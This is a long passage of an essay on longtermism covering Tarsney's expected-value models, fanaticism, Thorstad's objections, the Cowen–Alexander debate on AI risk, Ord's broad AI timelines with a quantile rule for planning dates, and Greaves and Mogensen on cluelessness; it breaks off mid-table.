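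Both sets of inputs are defensible, and their thresholds differ by a factor of 500,000. But a grant that wins at a rate near 0.006 would deliver about 99% of its value in the first 770 years after the thousand-year mark, so it doesn't win because of the astronomical future.

### If humanity settles other stars

In the cubic-growth model, people start settling other stars in a thousand years' time and spread outwards in all directions at a steady speed *s*. The settled region is a sphere, so its volume grows with the cube of time. The formula becomes

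EV = *p* × ∫₀ᵀ [*v* + *w* × *n*(*s*(*t* − *t*₀))] × *e*^(−*rt*) d*t*

Here *w* is the value produced around each star per year, *t*₀ is when settlement starts, and *n*(*x*) is the number of stars within *x* light-years of Earth. Tarsney assumes that settlers travel at a tenth of the speed of light and that each star supports 300 million people on average, which makes *w* 30,000 units. He sets *t*₀ at zero and *T* at 10¹⁴ years, when the last stars will have burned out.

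While settlers remain inside the Milky Way, *n* grows as *t*³, and the integral of *t*³*e*^(−*rt*) is 6/*r*⁴. With his numbers, the expected value is roughly

EV ≈ 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ / *r*⁴

This equals one unit when *r* is about 0.000135, or one nullifying event in 7,400 years. Because *r* is raised to the fourth power, the grant becomes 10,000 times more valuable if nullifying events are ten times rarer. The growth slows once settlers reach the edge of the galaxy, after 1.3 million years, because stars are much sparser beyond it. A higher *p* moves the threshold less here than in the steady-state model, because the threshold varies with the fourth root of *p*. Raising *p* 5,000-fold, to 10⁻¹⁰, only raises the threshold to about 0.001.

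| Nullifying events per year (*r*) | Value of the grant if humanity stays on Earth | If it settles other stars |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 10⁻³ | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 10⁻⁸ | 1.2 | 450 billion |

The vitamins are worth one unit in every row. If *r* is 10⁻⁵, nearly all of the grant's value arrives within about a million years, and Tarsney suggests that longtermists should perhaps think in thousands or millions of years rather than billions.

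He keeps *r* constant and doesn't assume that the risk of extinction will fall once people have settled other planets. Settlement protects against asteroids and supervolcanoes but much less against engineered pathogens or hostile AI, and new technologies may bring unforeseen dangers. He means the constant rate as a concession to critics, but it is a smaller concession than it seems because *r* applies only from a thousand years onwards. Most of the estimates of present risk he cites imply at least 10⁻⁴ a year, so anyone who uses the row for 10⁻⁶ is assuming that the risk will fall at least a hundredfold within a thousand years.

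### Averaging over what nobody knows

Nobody knows what *r* is, and in the cubic-growth model this uncertainty favors the grant. Suppose somebody is 99% sure that *r* is 0.01 and gives a 1% chance to 10⁻⁶. The grant's expected value is the average of its values at the two rates, weighted by their probabilities. At 10⁻⁶ the grant is worth 47 million units, so a 1% chance of that rate contributes about 470,000 units, compared with one unit for the vitamins. Averaging the rates first would give an *r* of about 0.0099 and wrongly value the grant at roughly a millionth of a unit.

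If ten thousand years passed without a nullifying event, she would have to conclude that the rate was almost certainly the lower one. The lowest rate she takes seriously is therefore the one that matters for the distant future, even if she thinks it improbable now.

Tarsney uses smaller probabilities than 1%. He thinks it would be overconfident to give less than one chance in a thousand to interstellar settlement or, if settlement happens, to a rate of 10⁻⁶ or lower. Together these make one chance in a million, and a one-in-a-million chance of 47 million units still has an expected value of 47 units. He then adds a one-in-a-hundred chance that settlers travel at 80% of the speed of light and a one-in-a-million chance that they surround stars with solar-powered computers running vast numbers of happy simulated minds. That raises the total to at least 160 billion units.

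A reviewer of the paper said they might put the chance of such speeds and computers as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Tarsney thinks that is overconfident but admits the evidence is inconclusive. Their disagreement matters less than it might because the figure of 47 units doesn't depend on such speeds or computers.

A more serious worry is that all these averages depend on survival being good. If civilisations move back and forth between good and terrible conditions, keeping one going for a million years might have an expected value near zero. Tarsney replies that the good and the bad would have to balance almost exactly, which would be an unlikely coincidence. His reply requires that people can measure each with a single number, which some philosophers deny.

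### Fanaticism

The 47 units depend on very small probabilities. The grant has a 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ chance of making the difference between survival and extinction, and most of its value then depends on assumptions with a one-in-a-million chance of being true. The foundation would be giving up 333 lives for a chance of about 1 in 50 quintillion of an enormous payoff. Letting tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs decide a choice is called fanaticism, and many people who otherwise accept expected value reasoning think it fails in cases like this.

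Tarsney suggests measuring how far a choice depends on such probabilities. His method is to order each option's possible outcomes from worst to best, cut the same small probability from both ends, and see how large the cut must be before the preferred option changes. For a grant like the one in his example, he thinks a cut of 10⁻¹⁸ or less could be enough. Someone who finds interstellar settlement and low *r* more likely than not, and who puts *p* at 10⁻⁷, might have to cut 10⁻⁸ or more. There is no agreement on how small a probability must be before a person may ignore it.

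Ignoring small probabilities also creates problems, as Greaves and MacAskill explain with an argument from the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas. Suppose you can save a thousand lives for certain. You are then offered a 99.9% chance of saving a million, which seems better, and then a slightly smaller chance of saving a billion. If each trade multiplies the chance by 0.999 and the number of lives by a thousand, then accepting 30,000 trades leaves you with roughly a one-in-ten-trillion chance of saving an unimaginable number. To avoid this, you must refuse some trade. If no prize, however large, would have persuaded you to accept it, you are assuming that no gain can make up for a slight fall in probability. You could instead deny that a series of improvements always adds up to an improvement, but that is also hard to believe.

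Greaves and MacAskill also argue that a society's choices needn't involve such small probabilities. They estimate that spending $1 billion on AI safety would have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. People wear seat belts on a 500-mile drive to guard against a smaller risk, about one in a million, and few people would call that fanatical. Greaves and MacAskill are less sure about individuals, because a $10,000 donation might lower the risk by only one in ten billion, and hardly any everyday decisions depend on a chance that small.

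Pooling money raises the chance of making a difference, but not the chance that the future will be vast. In Tarsney's cubic-growth model, even if a society could raise humanity's chance of survival by a full percentage point, most of the expected value of doing so would depend on interstellar settlement and on nullifying events being very rare. The AI calculation avoids this dependence because it uses a figure of only 10¹⁴ future lives, but it relies on the least certain of the risk estimates.

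In earlier work, Tarsney proposed a compromise in which people may ignore small probabilities unless one option has at least as good a chance as the other of reaching every level of total value, and a better chance of reaching some. An option with a small chance of a huge gain can meet this condition because people are so unsure how much value the universe contains apart from anything they do. He thinks this rule probably requires the foundation to choose the research if it has the higher expected value. But he calls such cases borderline and says other reasonable estimates would give the opposite answer.

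### How many decisions this covers

Thorstad argues in *The scope of longtermism* that long-term effects decide some choices, but far fewer than longtermists suppose. The main exception he grants is the Spaceguard Survey, which the US Congress began funding in the 1990s. The survey has found about 95% of the nearby asteroids more than a kilometre across, at a cost of about $70 million. Astronomers understand the danger well, have a good record of predicting orbits centuries ahead, and knew how to search for the asteroids.

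He may concede too much. He puts the cost of the survey at about $7 per life saved, using the lowest estimate he cites of the number of future lives, 10¹³. That figure seems to leave out the chance of an impact, which he gives as about one in 6,000 per century. Including it raises the cost to about $42,000, ten times that of the nets, even before allowing for the chance that people would fail to act on a warning. The survey still costs much less per life saved than the nets on larger estimates of the number of future lives, but the case for it then depends on those estimates.

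According to Thorstad, three features of most other decisions make it unlikely that long-term effects will dominate. The first is rapid diminution, which happens when the probability of a long-term effect falls faster than its size grows. Suppose the possible effects of an action follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of ten lives. The chance of saving more than 50 lives is then below one in a million, and astronomical benefits add practically nothing to the average. He bases his case for rapid diminution on studies in which the effects of even very large historical events often faded within decades.

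In Tarsney's model, a tenfold fall in *r* makes the grant 10,000 times more valuable within the galaxy. For this objection to work there, the average has to stay small, so each tenfold lower rate would have to be more than 10,000 times less likely than the one before. Tarsney sees no basis for probabilities that fall so steeply when nobody understands the future. Thorstad thinks longtermists have to show, case by case, that the probabilities fall more slowly. No observations of events thousands of years apart can settle this, so a great deal depends on who has the burden of proof.

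Thorstad's objection from washing out is that possible benefits and harms largely cancel. A person who knows nothing about an action's long-term effects should consider good and bad ones equally likely, and weak evidence should hardly change her mind. He gives a formula for this. If her initial opinion is a bell curve centred on zero with variance *P*, and a forecast has random errors with variance *N*, she should multiply the forecast by

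*D* = 1 / (1 + *N*/*P*)

If *N* is 99 times *P*, then *D* is 0.01, and a forecast that an action will save 1,000 lives should lead her to expect ten. A longtermist can accept that reduction if the stakes are millions of times larger. But if the errors are likely to be about as large as the forecast, then *D* shrinks with the square of the forecast. If her initial beliefs had a standard deviation of ten lives, a forecast of a billion lives would raise her expectation by only a ten-millionth of a life. This result depends mostly on the bell curve, which all but rules out enormous effects before she has looked at any evidence. Thorstad doesn't say that a bell curve is always the right choice.

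His best example of washing out is the funding of OpenAI by effective altruists, people who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible. They put at least $30 million into the company behind ChatGPT, hoping to make it more careful. In late 2023 they lost a fight over its board, and they may have helped to build what they feared. Greaves and MacAskill accept that work on AI safety is very uncertain, but think it too pessimistic to insist that it is no more likely to succeed than to backfire. Their view is plausible for the field as a whole, but much less so for any particular grant.

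Thorstad points out that people can only choose among options they are aware of. There may be seventeen children whose treatment for blindness, on the right days, would greatly improve the course of history, but a donor with $5,000 can't find them. She is choosing among half a dozen charities, and none of them is likely to change the far future much.

Greaves and MacAskill discuss a similar worry, that people in the Middle Ages who wanted to help the far future probably wouldn't have thought of promoting science and might have spread Christianity by force instead. They answer that a decision-maker can include a catch-all possibility for everything she hasn't thought of, and that not knowing the best option is no reason to reject a good one. This works for unknown options but less well for unknown consequences, because she still has to decide whether the catch-all makes her action look better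 or worse.

Mathers (2025), in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, asked the Effective Altruism Forum for replies. The commenter "trammell" answered that one good option is enough to answer all three objections. Any donor can give a dollar to a group that tracks asteroids, such as the B612 Foundation. If that does more good in the long term than the best near-term charity does now, long-term effects determine every choice about where to donate, no matter how many other projects fail.

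The logic is correct, but several people in the discussion doubted that the option was good enough. One said that the field may already have all the money it needs, and that if AI is as dangerous as many longtermists think, tracking asteroids might protect humanity for only about three decades before AI determined humanity's fate. Karthik Tadepalli objected that longtermists mostly fund work on AI, which a case with different premises can't justify. Trammell replied that he was defending only the narrow claim about decisions. Even that claim depends on there being about 10¹⁷ future lives, the number at which finding more asteroids matches the nets.

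The exchange is partly about what longtermism should cover. Greaves and Tarsney point out in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard arguments support only a minimal form, in which a few opportunities to protect the far future are extremely valuable. An expansive form would apply to nearly all choices. Thorstad gives the example of a person who could buy cheaper breakfast cereal and donate the savings to reduce extinction risk. If such donations do 10²⁰ times as much good as anything else, she should buy the cheaper cereal. If they do a hundred times as much, she should probably donate more but can choose her cereal by taste.

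### Whether the danger will pass

Many longtermists say that the risk of extinction is high and that this makes reducing it urgent. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, argues that a high risk usually makes reducing it less valuable. If humanity faces the same risk *q* in every century, it can expect to survive (1 − *q*)/*q* centuries. Removing all of this century's risk would raise that figure from four to five if the risk is 20%, and from 99 to 100 if it is 1%. The gain is one century in both cases, because the later risks remain.

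Preventing extinction now is worth far more if the danger is temporary. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later one, humanity can expect to survive 8,000 centuries, and removing this century's risk adds another 2,000. The enormous value of prevention therefore depends on the risk falling a long way and staying low. Thorstad thinks the usual arguments that it will are weak. In another paper, *Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, he argues that leading calculations overstate by many orders of magnitude the value of reducing the risk, partly because they leave out how later risks add up.

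Mathers also describes the objection that longtermists tend to assume there will be as many people as resources allow, even though birth rates have fallen below the level needed to replace the population as countries have grown richer. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in the same discussion that very large populations only have to be reasonably possible. Some people want to create vast numbers of digital minds, and few seem opposed. He also expects low birth rates to be temporary, because people who have more children will make up a growing share of later generations.

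Greenblatt pointed out that the same sort of reply applies to extinction risk, and Chappell answered Schwitzgebel this way. If the risk has a 10% chance of falling to 0.01% per century and otherwise stays at 20%, removing this century's risk would add about 200 centuries on average, compared with one if the risk were certain to stay at 20%. This large gain doesn't depend on a tiny probability. If the chance of the risk falling were one in a million, removing this century's risk would add practically nothing beyond the one century, unless the safe future were also vastly longer or more populous.

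## The case that errors in both directions call for wider planning

Greenblatt and Chappell both answer their critics by refusing to settle on a single picture of the future. A similar idea applies to dates. Some things have come sooner than technology forecasters expected, so the forecasters' bad record may be a reason to prepare for earlier dates as well as later ones. People often conclude from that record only that predicted events will come late or never. This argument mostly concerns events that might happen within the next few decades, such as the arrival of advanced AI, and has little bearing on the year 5000.

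### Misses on both sides

The argument has six steps:

1. People who forecast when a technology will arrive are often wrong by many years.
2. Some technologies arrive sooner than forecast, and others arrive later or never.
3. Nobody can reliably tell in advance which way a particular forecast will miss.
4. So a poor record is a reason to give more probability to dates on both sides of a forecast.
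5. Planners should allow for every date that has a substantial probability.
6. So planners who distrust forecasts should prepare for a wider range of dates, instead of moving every date later.

In February 1950, Waldemar Kaempffert described life in the year 2000 for the magazine *Popular Mechanics*. He expected the housewife to clean her home with a hose, because everything in it would be waterproof. She might also wash her dishes down the drain, since they would be made of cheap plastic that melted in hot water. People still do neither, but Justin Weinberg, who discusses the article in Daily Nous' *Thinking about Life with AI*, gives it some credit for foreseeing video calls. One of his readers found the household predictions ridiculous.

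Forecasts of AI progress missed in the other direction. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten says that AI had moved faster since 2017 than most people expected. He thought GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, more or less qualified as the kind of general AI that most people had placed decades away. Over about five years, users of the forecasting site Metaculus cut their average forecast of the time left until artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person across most tasks, from around 50 years to around five.

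Two examples show that both kinds of miss happen, but not how often. Researchers have tried to measure whether most forecasts of new technology give dates that are too early. If they do, planners could correct for that and step 3 would be too strong, but planners would still need a range. Suppose that a forecaster's past predictions came true three years late on average, but individual ones ranged from five years early to fifteen years late. If she now predicts that something will happen in 2040, her record suggests a best guess of 2043 and a range from 2035 to 2055. Even with the later best guess, she still has to prepare for a date five years before the one she first gave.

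### Cowen's case for pressing ahead

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen says that nobody at the beginning of printing or of the fossil fuel era had much idea what changes would follow. Printing helped bring about the scientific revolution, but it also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler and perhaps fed the religious wars of the seventeenth century. Cowen thinks that anyone who could replay history would still choose to have printing.

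He therefore recommends "radical agnosticism" about predictions that AI will destroy humanity, since every specific scenario is unlikely. He also suspects that people who think about such futures from scratch grow gloomier the longer they go on. Destruction is easier to imagine than how a greatly changed society would hold together.

Cowen argues that Americans have lived through an unusual period of safety and slow technological change, and that it is ending whatever they do about AI. Someone might object that they wouldn't board a plane if they had no idea whether it could land, but Cowen answers that nobody can choose to stay on the ground. A country that held AI back would face the upheaval without the benefits, which might include help against other threats to humanity. China might also build the technology first, and he sees no prospect of an international agreement to prevent that.

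The strongest version of Cowen's argument is that going ahead with AI and holding back both have unknown consequences, so a frightening story about going ahead can't settle the matter. He thinks people should therefore rely on the long record of inventions that did more good than harm. He still supports research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people want, and has funded some of it. According to the description of a podcast he announced in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he thinks people who worry about AI need a more convincing case and are too willing to reduce freedom over a risk that is far from certain.

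The comparison requires more foresight than Cowen thinks other people have. He has to predict that the present calm will end soon, that AI's benefits will be immense, and that governments won't agree to slow down. Even his statement that AI will probably upset most people's plans is, as Weinberg points out, a bold prediction. Cowen could reply that these are broad judgements, not detailed scenarios. But "AI could kill everyone" is also a broad judgement, and many different chains of events could lead to that outcome.

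### The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy

Alexander accuses Cowen of what he calls the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy, the reasoning that because nobody has any idea how a situation will turn out, it will turn out fine. He says people had long made the same mistake about when advanced AI would arrive, taking their ignorance of the date as a sign that it was far away.

His main example is an alien starship, a hundred miles long, that astronomers spot on its way to Earth. Nobody would know what to expect, and that uncertainty wouldn't be reassuring. Cowen might say that being killed by the aliens is only one possibility among a hundred, but the number of possibilities depends on how finely someone chooses to describe them. Someone could always add aliens who have come to trade, to preach, or to give gifts. Time can be divided in the same way. AI has only a small chance of transforming the world in any particular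 year, but that doesn't make it unlikely to do so within the next ten.

Alexander also rejects the rule that people should treat a risk as zero until somebody proves it exists. He recalls doctors who told the public not to worry early in the COVID-19 pandemic because they had found no studies showing that the new virus could spread between people.

The most plausible version of Cowen's argument that Alexander considers relies on a base rate. None of about a hundred major inventions since farming began has killed humanity, so the chance that the next one will is close to zero. Alexander answers that a more intelligent human species has followed a less intelligent one about a dozen times, and the earlier species was wiped out each time, so the base rate is close to 100%. Writers on the forum LessWrong call this kind of exchange "reference class tennis", in which each side can keep naming groups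 of past cases that support its own estimate of the danger.

The base rates for inventions and for human species are both weak evidence. If every major invention had carried a 1% risk of killing everyone, humanity would still have had a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of surviving a hundred of them, so the record doesn't rule out a risk of that size. The record also couldn't include an invention that killed everyone, because nobody would have survived to record it. The record of human species is even weaker evidence, because no earlier species designed its successor, and some may have gradually evolved into the next one without competing with it. Inventions are probably the better comparison for AI that people use as a tool, and species for AI that pursues goals of its own. People therefore have to decide what sort of thing AI will be before they can choose a base rate.

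Alexander put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 33%, and he complains that Cowen's phrase "distant possibility" could mean that, or 1%, or anything between. The criticism is fair because even a 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which many people would work hard to prevent. But he doesn't answer Cowen's claim that holding back is dangerous too. An estimate of the risk of going ahead is little help in choosing between the two without an estimate of the risk of holding back.

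### The trouble with 50%

The weak part of Alexander's reply is his rule for total ignorance. He says that if you know nothing about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", you should give it a probability of 50%, and that anyone who gives a different number must have a specific reason.

This is a version of the principle of indifference, under which people should consider possibilities equally likely if they have no reason to favour any of them. But the answer depends on how they list the possibilities. Suppose somebody who knows nothing about AI considers three statements: that it will transform the world by 2030, by 2050, and by 2100. If she gives each of them a 50% probability, she rules out the transformation happening between 2030 and 2100, even though she has no reason to.

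Spreading her probability evenly over the dates doesn't solve the problem, because spreading it evenly over the speed of the work is just as reasonable and gives a very different forecast. Suppose she knows only that the remaining work will take between 10 and 100 years. If she considers every length of time in that range equally likely, the chance of finishing within 20 years is 10/90, or 11%. But she could describe the same ignorance by saying that researchers will complete between 1% and 10% of the work each year, and consider every speed in that range equally likely. To finish within 20 years they must complete at least 5% a year, and the chance of that is 5/9, or 56%.

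In the nineteenth century, the mathematician Joseph Bertrand raised a similar difficulty about lines drawn at random across a circle. Philosophers have proposed several solutions, but Shackel concludes in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* that none of them works and that the paradox still refutes the general principle.

Alexander later defended his rule in a post for subscribers, where, according to a thread on the forum The Motte, *Culture War Roundup for the week of January 15, 2024*, he replied that it covers only elementary statements and not combinations of them. A critic in the thread asked how anyone could tell whether a statement was elementary without understanding the words. Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) repeated the rule but accepted that people know something about AI. Most technologies don't destroy the world,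 which is a reason to start with a low probability, though AI seems more dangerous than a new way of cracking walnuts. He then gave a 20% chance that AI would destroy humanity before 2100.

That concession makes the 50% rule almost irrelevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) doubts that anyone ever completely lacks evidence, except in artificial examples. If so, Alexander can't use ignorance to establish a high probability of disaster, and Cowen can't use it to establish a low one.

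### Ord's case for a broad distribution

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, applies this sort of reasoning to AI timelines, which are probability distributions over when AI will reach a given level of capability or effect. In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026), he argues that the debate between people with "short" and "long" timelines is mostly a mistake, and that nearly everyone should have broad ones.

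His main reason is that experts still disagree even though they all follow the evidence. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said in early 2025 that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly exist by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, gave 2045 as his median date for AI that can do all remote work. Anyone confident in a narrow range has to believe that equally informed people outside it are almost certainly wrong, but when such people disagree, each side turns out to be closer to the truth about half the time.

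The experts' own distributions are also wide. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher known for expecting advanced AI soon, considers 2028 the most likely year for AI that matches top human experts at almost all mental work, but he gives it a 27% chance of arriving by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest 10% and the latest 10% of his probability, runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. His forecast puts 28% of the probability in the current American presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that, and 24% in all later terms. Someone who planned only for the most likely term would ignore 65% of the probability.

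Ord forecasts when transformative AI will arrive. He loosely defines it as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval is 3 to 100 years away, or roughly 2029 to 2126. He gives it about a one in five chance of arriving within five years.

Disagreement among experts supports a distribution this wide only if nobody can tell which of them are more reliable. At present nobody can, because no expert has a record of forecasting events like this one, though it would be reasonable to give less weight to someone who stands to profit from a forecast. Some of the disagreement is also only apparent, because experts are forecasting different things. AI that does all remote work, AI that matches top experts and AI that doubles the rate of progress might arrive years apart, so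 two people who expect the same future could name different dates.

Experts' revisions to their forecasts are better evidence of how little they know. Since 2023, Kokotajlo's timeline has moved later and Erdil's has moved earlier. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) reports that many experts' timelines lengthened over a year, and that opinion then swung back within months. The programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025, and two months later said they were "rocking the profession". Experts can't foresee which way the next piece of news will move their forecasts, because if they could, they would already have revised them.

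Ord warns politicians about two mistakes. One is to pick whichever date is most convenient because experts consider it possible. A mayor who hears that the volcano beside her town has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't carry on as if it won't erupt just because it might not. The other is to wait for certainty. Ord expects people to stay uncertain about AI until its effects are upon them, when only hasty and crude responses will be left.

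### When to be ready

A planner can't determine from the range alone when her preparations should be finished. Two people can accept Ord's whole distribution but aim for dates decades apart because they disagree about whether it is worse to be ready too early or too late.

Suppose that each year of being ready too early costs 1 and each year of being late costs *k*. Let *F*(*d*) be the probability that the technology arrives by date *d*. If a planner who means to be ready at *d* puts it off a little longer, one of two things happens:

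- with probability *F*(*d*) the technology is already there, and the delay costs her *k* per year
- with probability 1 − *F*(*d*) it hasn't arrived, and the delay saves her 1 per year.

She should keep putting it off for as long as she expects to save more than she loses, and stop when the two are equal:

*k* × *F*(*d*) = 1 − *F*(*d*), which gives *F*(*d*) = 1/(1 + *k*)

The best date is therefore the one by which the technology has a 1/(1 + *k*) chance of having arrived, which statisticians call the 1/(1 + *k*) quantile. According to *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015), this result goes back at least to 1978, and electricity companies use it to decide how much power to hold in reserve when renewable output is uncertain.

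With Ord's figures, the rule gives these dates:

| Cost of a late year compared with an early one (*k*) | Chance that AI has arrived | Date to be ready |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 2029 |
| 4 | 20% | about 2031 |
| 1 | 50% | 2038 |
| 1/2 | 67% | about 2050 |
| 1/9 | 90% | 2126 |

Ord doesn't give a date for 67%, so the one in the table comes from drawing a smooth curve through his median and the end of his interval.

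A forecast is a whole distribution, so no single date in the table is the forecast. *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* (2018) takes this view, and treats choosing one number from the distribution as a decision that depends on how bad each kind of error would be. A planner can aim for 2031 without believing that AI will probably arrive by then. On Ord's figures there is an 80% chance that she will be ready too early, and she accepts that because each year of being late would be four times as bad for her as each year of being early.

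The rule also shows how greater uncertainty should change a plan. Suppose another forecaster shares Ord's median of 2038 but gives only a 20% chance of arrival by 2036. If *k* is 4, she should aim for 2036, five years later than someone with Ord's broader distribution. Distrust of forecasts is therefore a reason to plan for an earlier date if being late does more harm than being early. It is a reason to plan for a later date only if being early does more harm, and it makes no difference if the harms are equal.

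Planners don't need to know much about the distant end of the distribution either. If Ord moved the end of his interval from 2126 to 3026 but still gave a 20% chance of arrival by 2031, the date for *k* = 4 wouldn't change. By contrast, most of the value of Tarsney's grant came from very improbable futures.

Harm sometimes comes mostly at once instead of building up year by year, as when a volcano erupts near a town with no evacuation plan. Suppose that being unprepared causes a single loss of *L*, and keeping the preparations in place still costs 1 per year. Then it is worth being ready in any year when the chance of the event, multiplied by *L*, is more than 1. Ord's one-in-five chance over five years is about 4.4% per year, so a country should be ready immediately if the loss would exceed the cost of about 23 years of staying prepared. If the loss is human extinction, almost any preparation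 that works would pass this test.

### When being early costs more

Some preparations do harm if they are made too soon. Suppose a country expects AI to take over reading X-rays and must decide when to stop training doctors to read them. If it stops too early, patients will wait longer for a diagnosis, and if it stops too late, some doctors will have to retrain. If a year of shortage does twice as much harm as a year of surplus, *k* is 1/2, and the country should keep training doctors until the date by which it thinks there is a two-thirds chance that AI will have taken over.

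Preparations can also go out of date. Ord points out that nine years before he wrote, neither large language models nor the transformer, the design they are built on, existed. Rules that suit today's systems might not fit those of 2035, when different companies might be in the lead and the public might feel very differently about AI.

An early measure can strengthen what it was meant to hold back. The United States has restricted sales of advanced computer chips to China since 2022. If transformative AI arrives soon, the restrictions may keep China behind, but if it arrives in 2035, Chinese firms will have had 13 years to build their own chip industry. Ord says officials considered this danger when they drafted the rules but were thinking of shorter timelines.

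People who give early warnings also risk their credibility. Kokotajlo helped to write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances very fast. Many news outlets reported it as a firm prediction, though he and his co-authors had meant it as an illustration. Ord expects some people to dismiss the whole subject if 2027 passes without a transformation. People who lose their audience in 2028 because of an early warning may be unable to help in 2035.

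Cowen's worry about freedom is also relevant, because restrictions on AI would take away some liberty and delay some benefits every year they were in force. Research on how to make AI safe costs comparatively little, so someone who accepts all of Ord's probabilities could want the research finished by 2031 and the restrictions only much later, if at all. Alexander, who thinks disaster is fairly likely, would say that acting too late does far more harm than Cowen supposes. Better forecasts of when AI will arrive wouldn't settle that disagreement, because it is about the size of *k*.

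The dates in the table are much more sensitive to *k* when it is small. Raising *k* from 4 to 9 makes the date only two years earlier, but lowering it from 1 to 1/2 makes it about twelve years later. Planners who are sure that lateness is the worse error therefore need only a rough estimate of how much worse it is. The rule also assumes that preparation helps no matter when it happens. If an attempt to prepare makes the outcome worse, as effective altruists' funding of OpenAI may have done, choosing a different date will not fix the problem.

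## The case that we cannot tell help from harm

Poor forecasts may be a reason to doubt whether an action helps at all, as well as a reason to allow for dates both earlier and later than expected. Philosophers who raise this objection think people are often clueless about whether an act's total effects are better or worse than those of an alternative.

### Effects that cancel

James Lenman gave the problem its modern form in "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000), an attack on consequentialism, the view that only an act's consequences make it right or wrong. An act's consequences continue for as long as history does, and the person choosing can foresee almost none of them, so Lenman thought they couldn't guide her. Mogensen's "Maximal cluelessness" (2019) illustrates the point with a story told by a priest in Passau. As a boy, the priest's predecessor had saved another boy from drowning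 in the Danube, and he said that the boy he saved was Adolf Hitler.

Even trivial acts can have effects on that scale. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves describes someone who stops to help an old lady across the road. Both of them get home slightly later and delay other people by a few seconds. If one of those people conceives a child that day, the delay will almost certainly change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different person is then born, lives a different life and has different descendants. Moore's suggestion that effects become trivial over time therefore looks wrong.

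An act's unforeseen good and bad effects don't cancel out. If an act has *n* independent later effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the typical size of their total grows with √*n*. After a million such effects, the total is typically about 800 units above or below zero, which is far more than the value of helping someone across a road.

Greaves concludes that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that helping the old lady will turn out better than walking past, but she thinks the decision is still easy. For every story in which helping leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which walking past does. These possibilities cancel out in the expected value, leaving only the benefit to the old lady. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it is harmless.

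Lenman objects that this relies on the principle of indifference, which gives contradictory answers. Greaves replies that a principle can fail in general and still work in particular cases. Researchers who interpret medical trials often start from a neutral prior, and someone who rejected all such reasoning would have no reason to believe her doctor about what a test result means. Mason (2004), in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*, admits that she can't defend the principle independently but thinks practical reasoning would collapse without it. Burch-Brown (2014), in *Clues for Consequentialists*, adds that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even if nobody can trace the consequences of a single act.

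### Reasons on both sides

Greaves is more worried about what she calls complex cluelessness. In these cases, we have some reasons to think one act's unforeseeable effects will tend to be much better than the alternative's, other reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other.

Her main example is giving away bednets. Saving children from malaria directly increases the population, but parents who expect their children to survive may have fewer of them. According to Mogensen, many studies find that smaller families fully offset the lives saved, while others find that they offset them only partly. Even if researchers settled that question, they would still have to decide whether a larger population is good, since it strains land and wildlife more but also contains more inventors. Foreign charities may also make citizens less likely to demand proper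 healthcare from their own governments.

The case for thinking the world overpopulated relies on different facts from the case for thinking it underpopulated, so these arguments don't mirror each other as the two stories about the dictator do. Being unsure which is stronger is no reason to treat them as exactly equal. Real acts may often involve both kinds of cluelessness. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* rejects Greaves's distinction altogether and concludes that the problem is worse than she believes.

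Greaves admits that choosing a job or deciding whether to have children has the same structure, and that most people manage such choices without much distress. Someone paralysed by every such decision would seem close to mentally ill. She therefore leaves open whether donors should be any more troubled. Longtermist donors might have more reason to be, because nearly everything at stake for them lies in effects that nobody can foresee or check, whereas a person choosing a job cares mostly about the next few decades and will see how much of that turns out.

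### A range of probabilities

Greaves and Mogensen represent complex cluelessness with imprecise credences, which are degrees of belief given by sets of probabilities instead of single numbers. Someone might be able to say only that the chance of an event is between 30% and 80%, with no reason to prefer any number in that range. An act then has a range of expected values, one for each probability in the set. Mogensen combines this with the maximality rule, under which a person should prefer one act to another only if it has the higher expected value under every probability in the set. They may choose any act that no alternative beats in this way.

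Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, apply the rule to an example of Mogensen's. A donor can pay for bednets or give to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to critically ill children. The nets are worth 10 units to a child they save, and the wish is worth 1 unit to a child who receives it. Future generations get −100 if resources run out and 50 if they don't. If the donor pays for the wish, the chance that resources run out is 30%. If she pays for nets, it is some number *p* between 30% and 80%. The expected values are:

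- Wish: 1 + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 50 = 6
- Nets: 10 + *p* × (−100) + (1 − *p*) × 50 = 60 − 150*p*

| Chance that resources run out if she buys nets | Value of the nets | Value of the wish |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15 | 6 |
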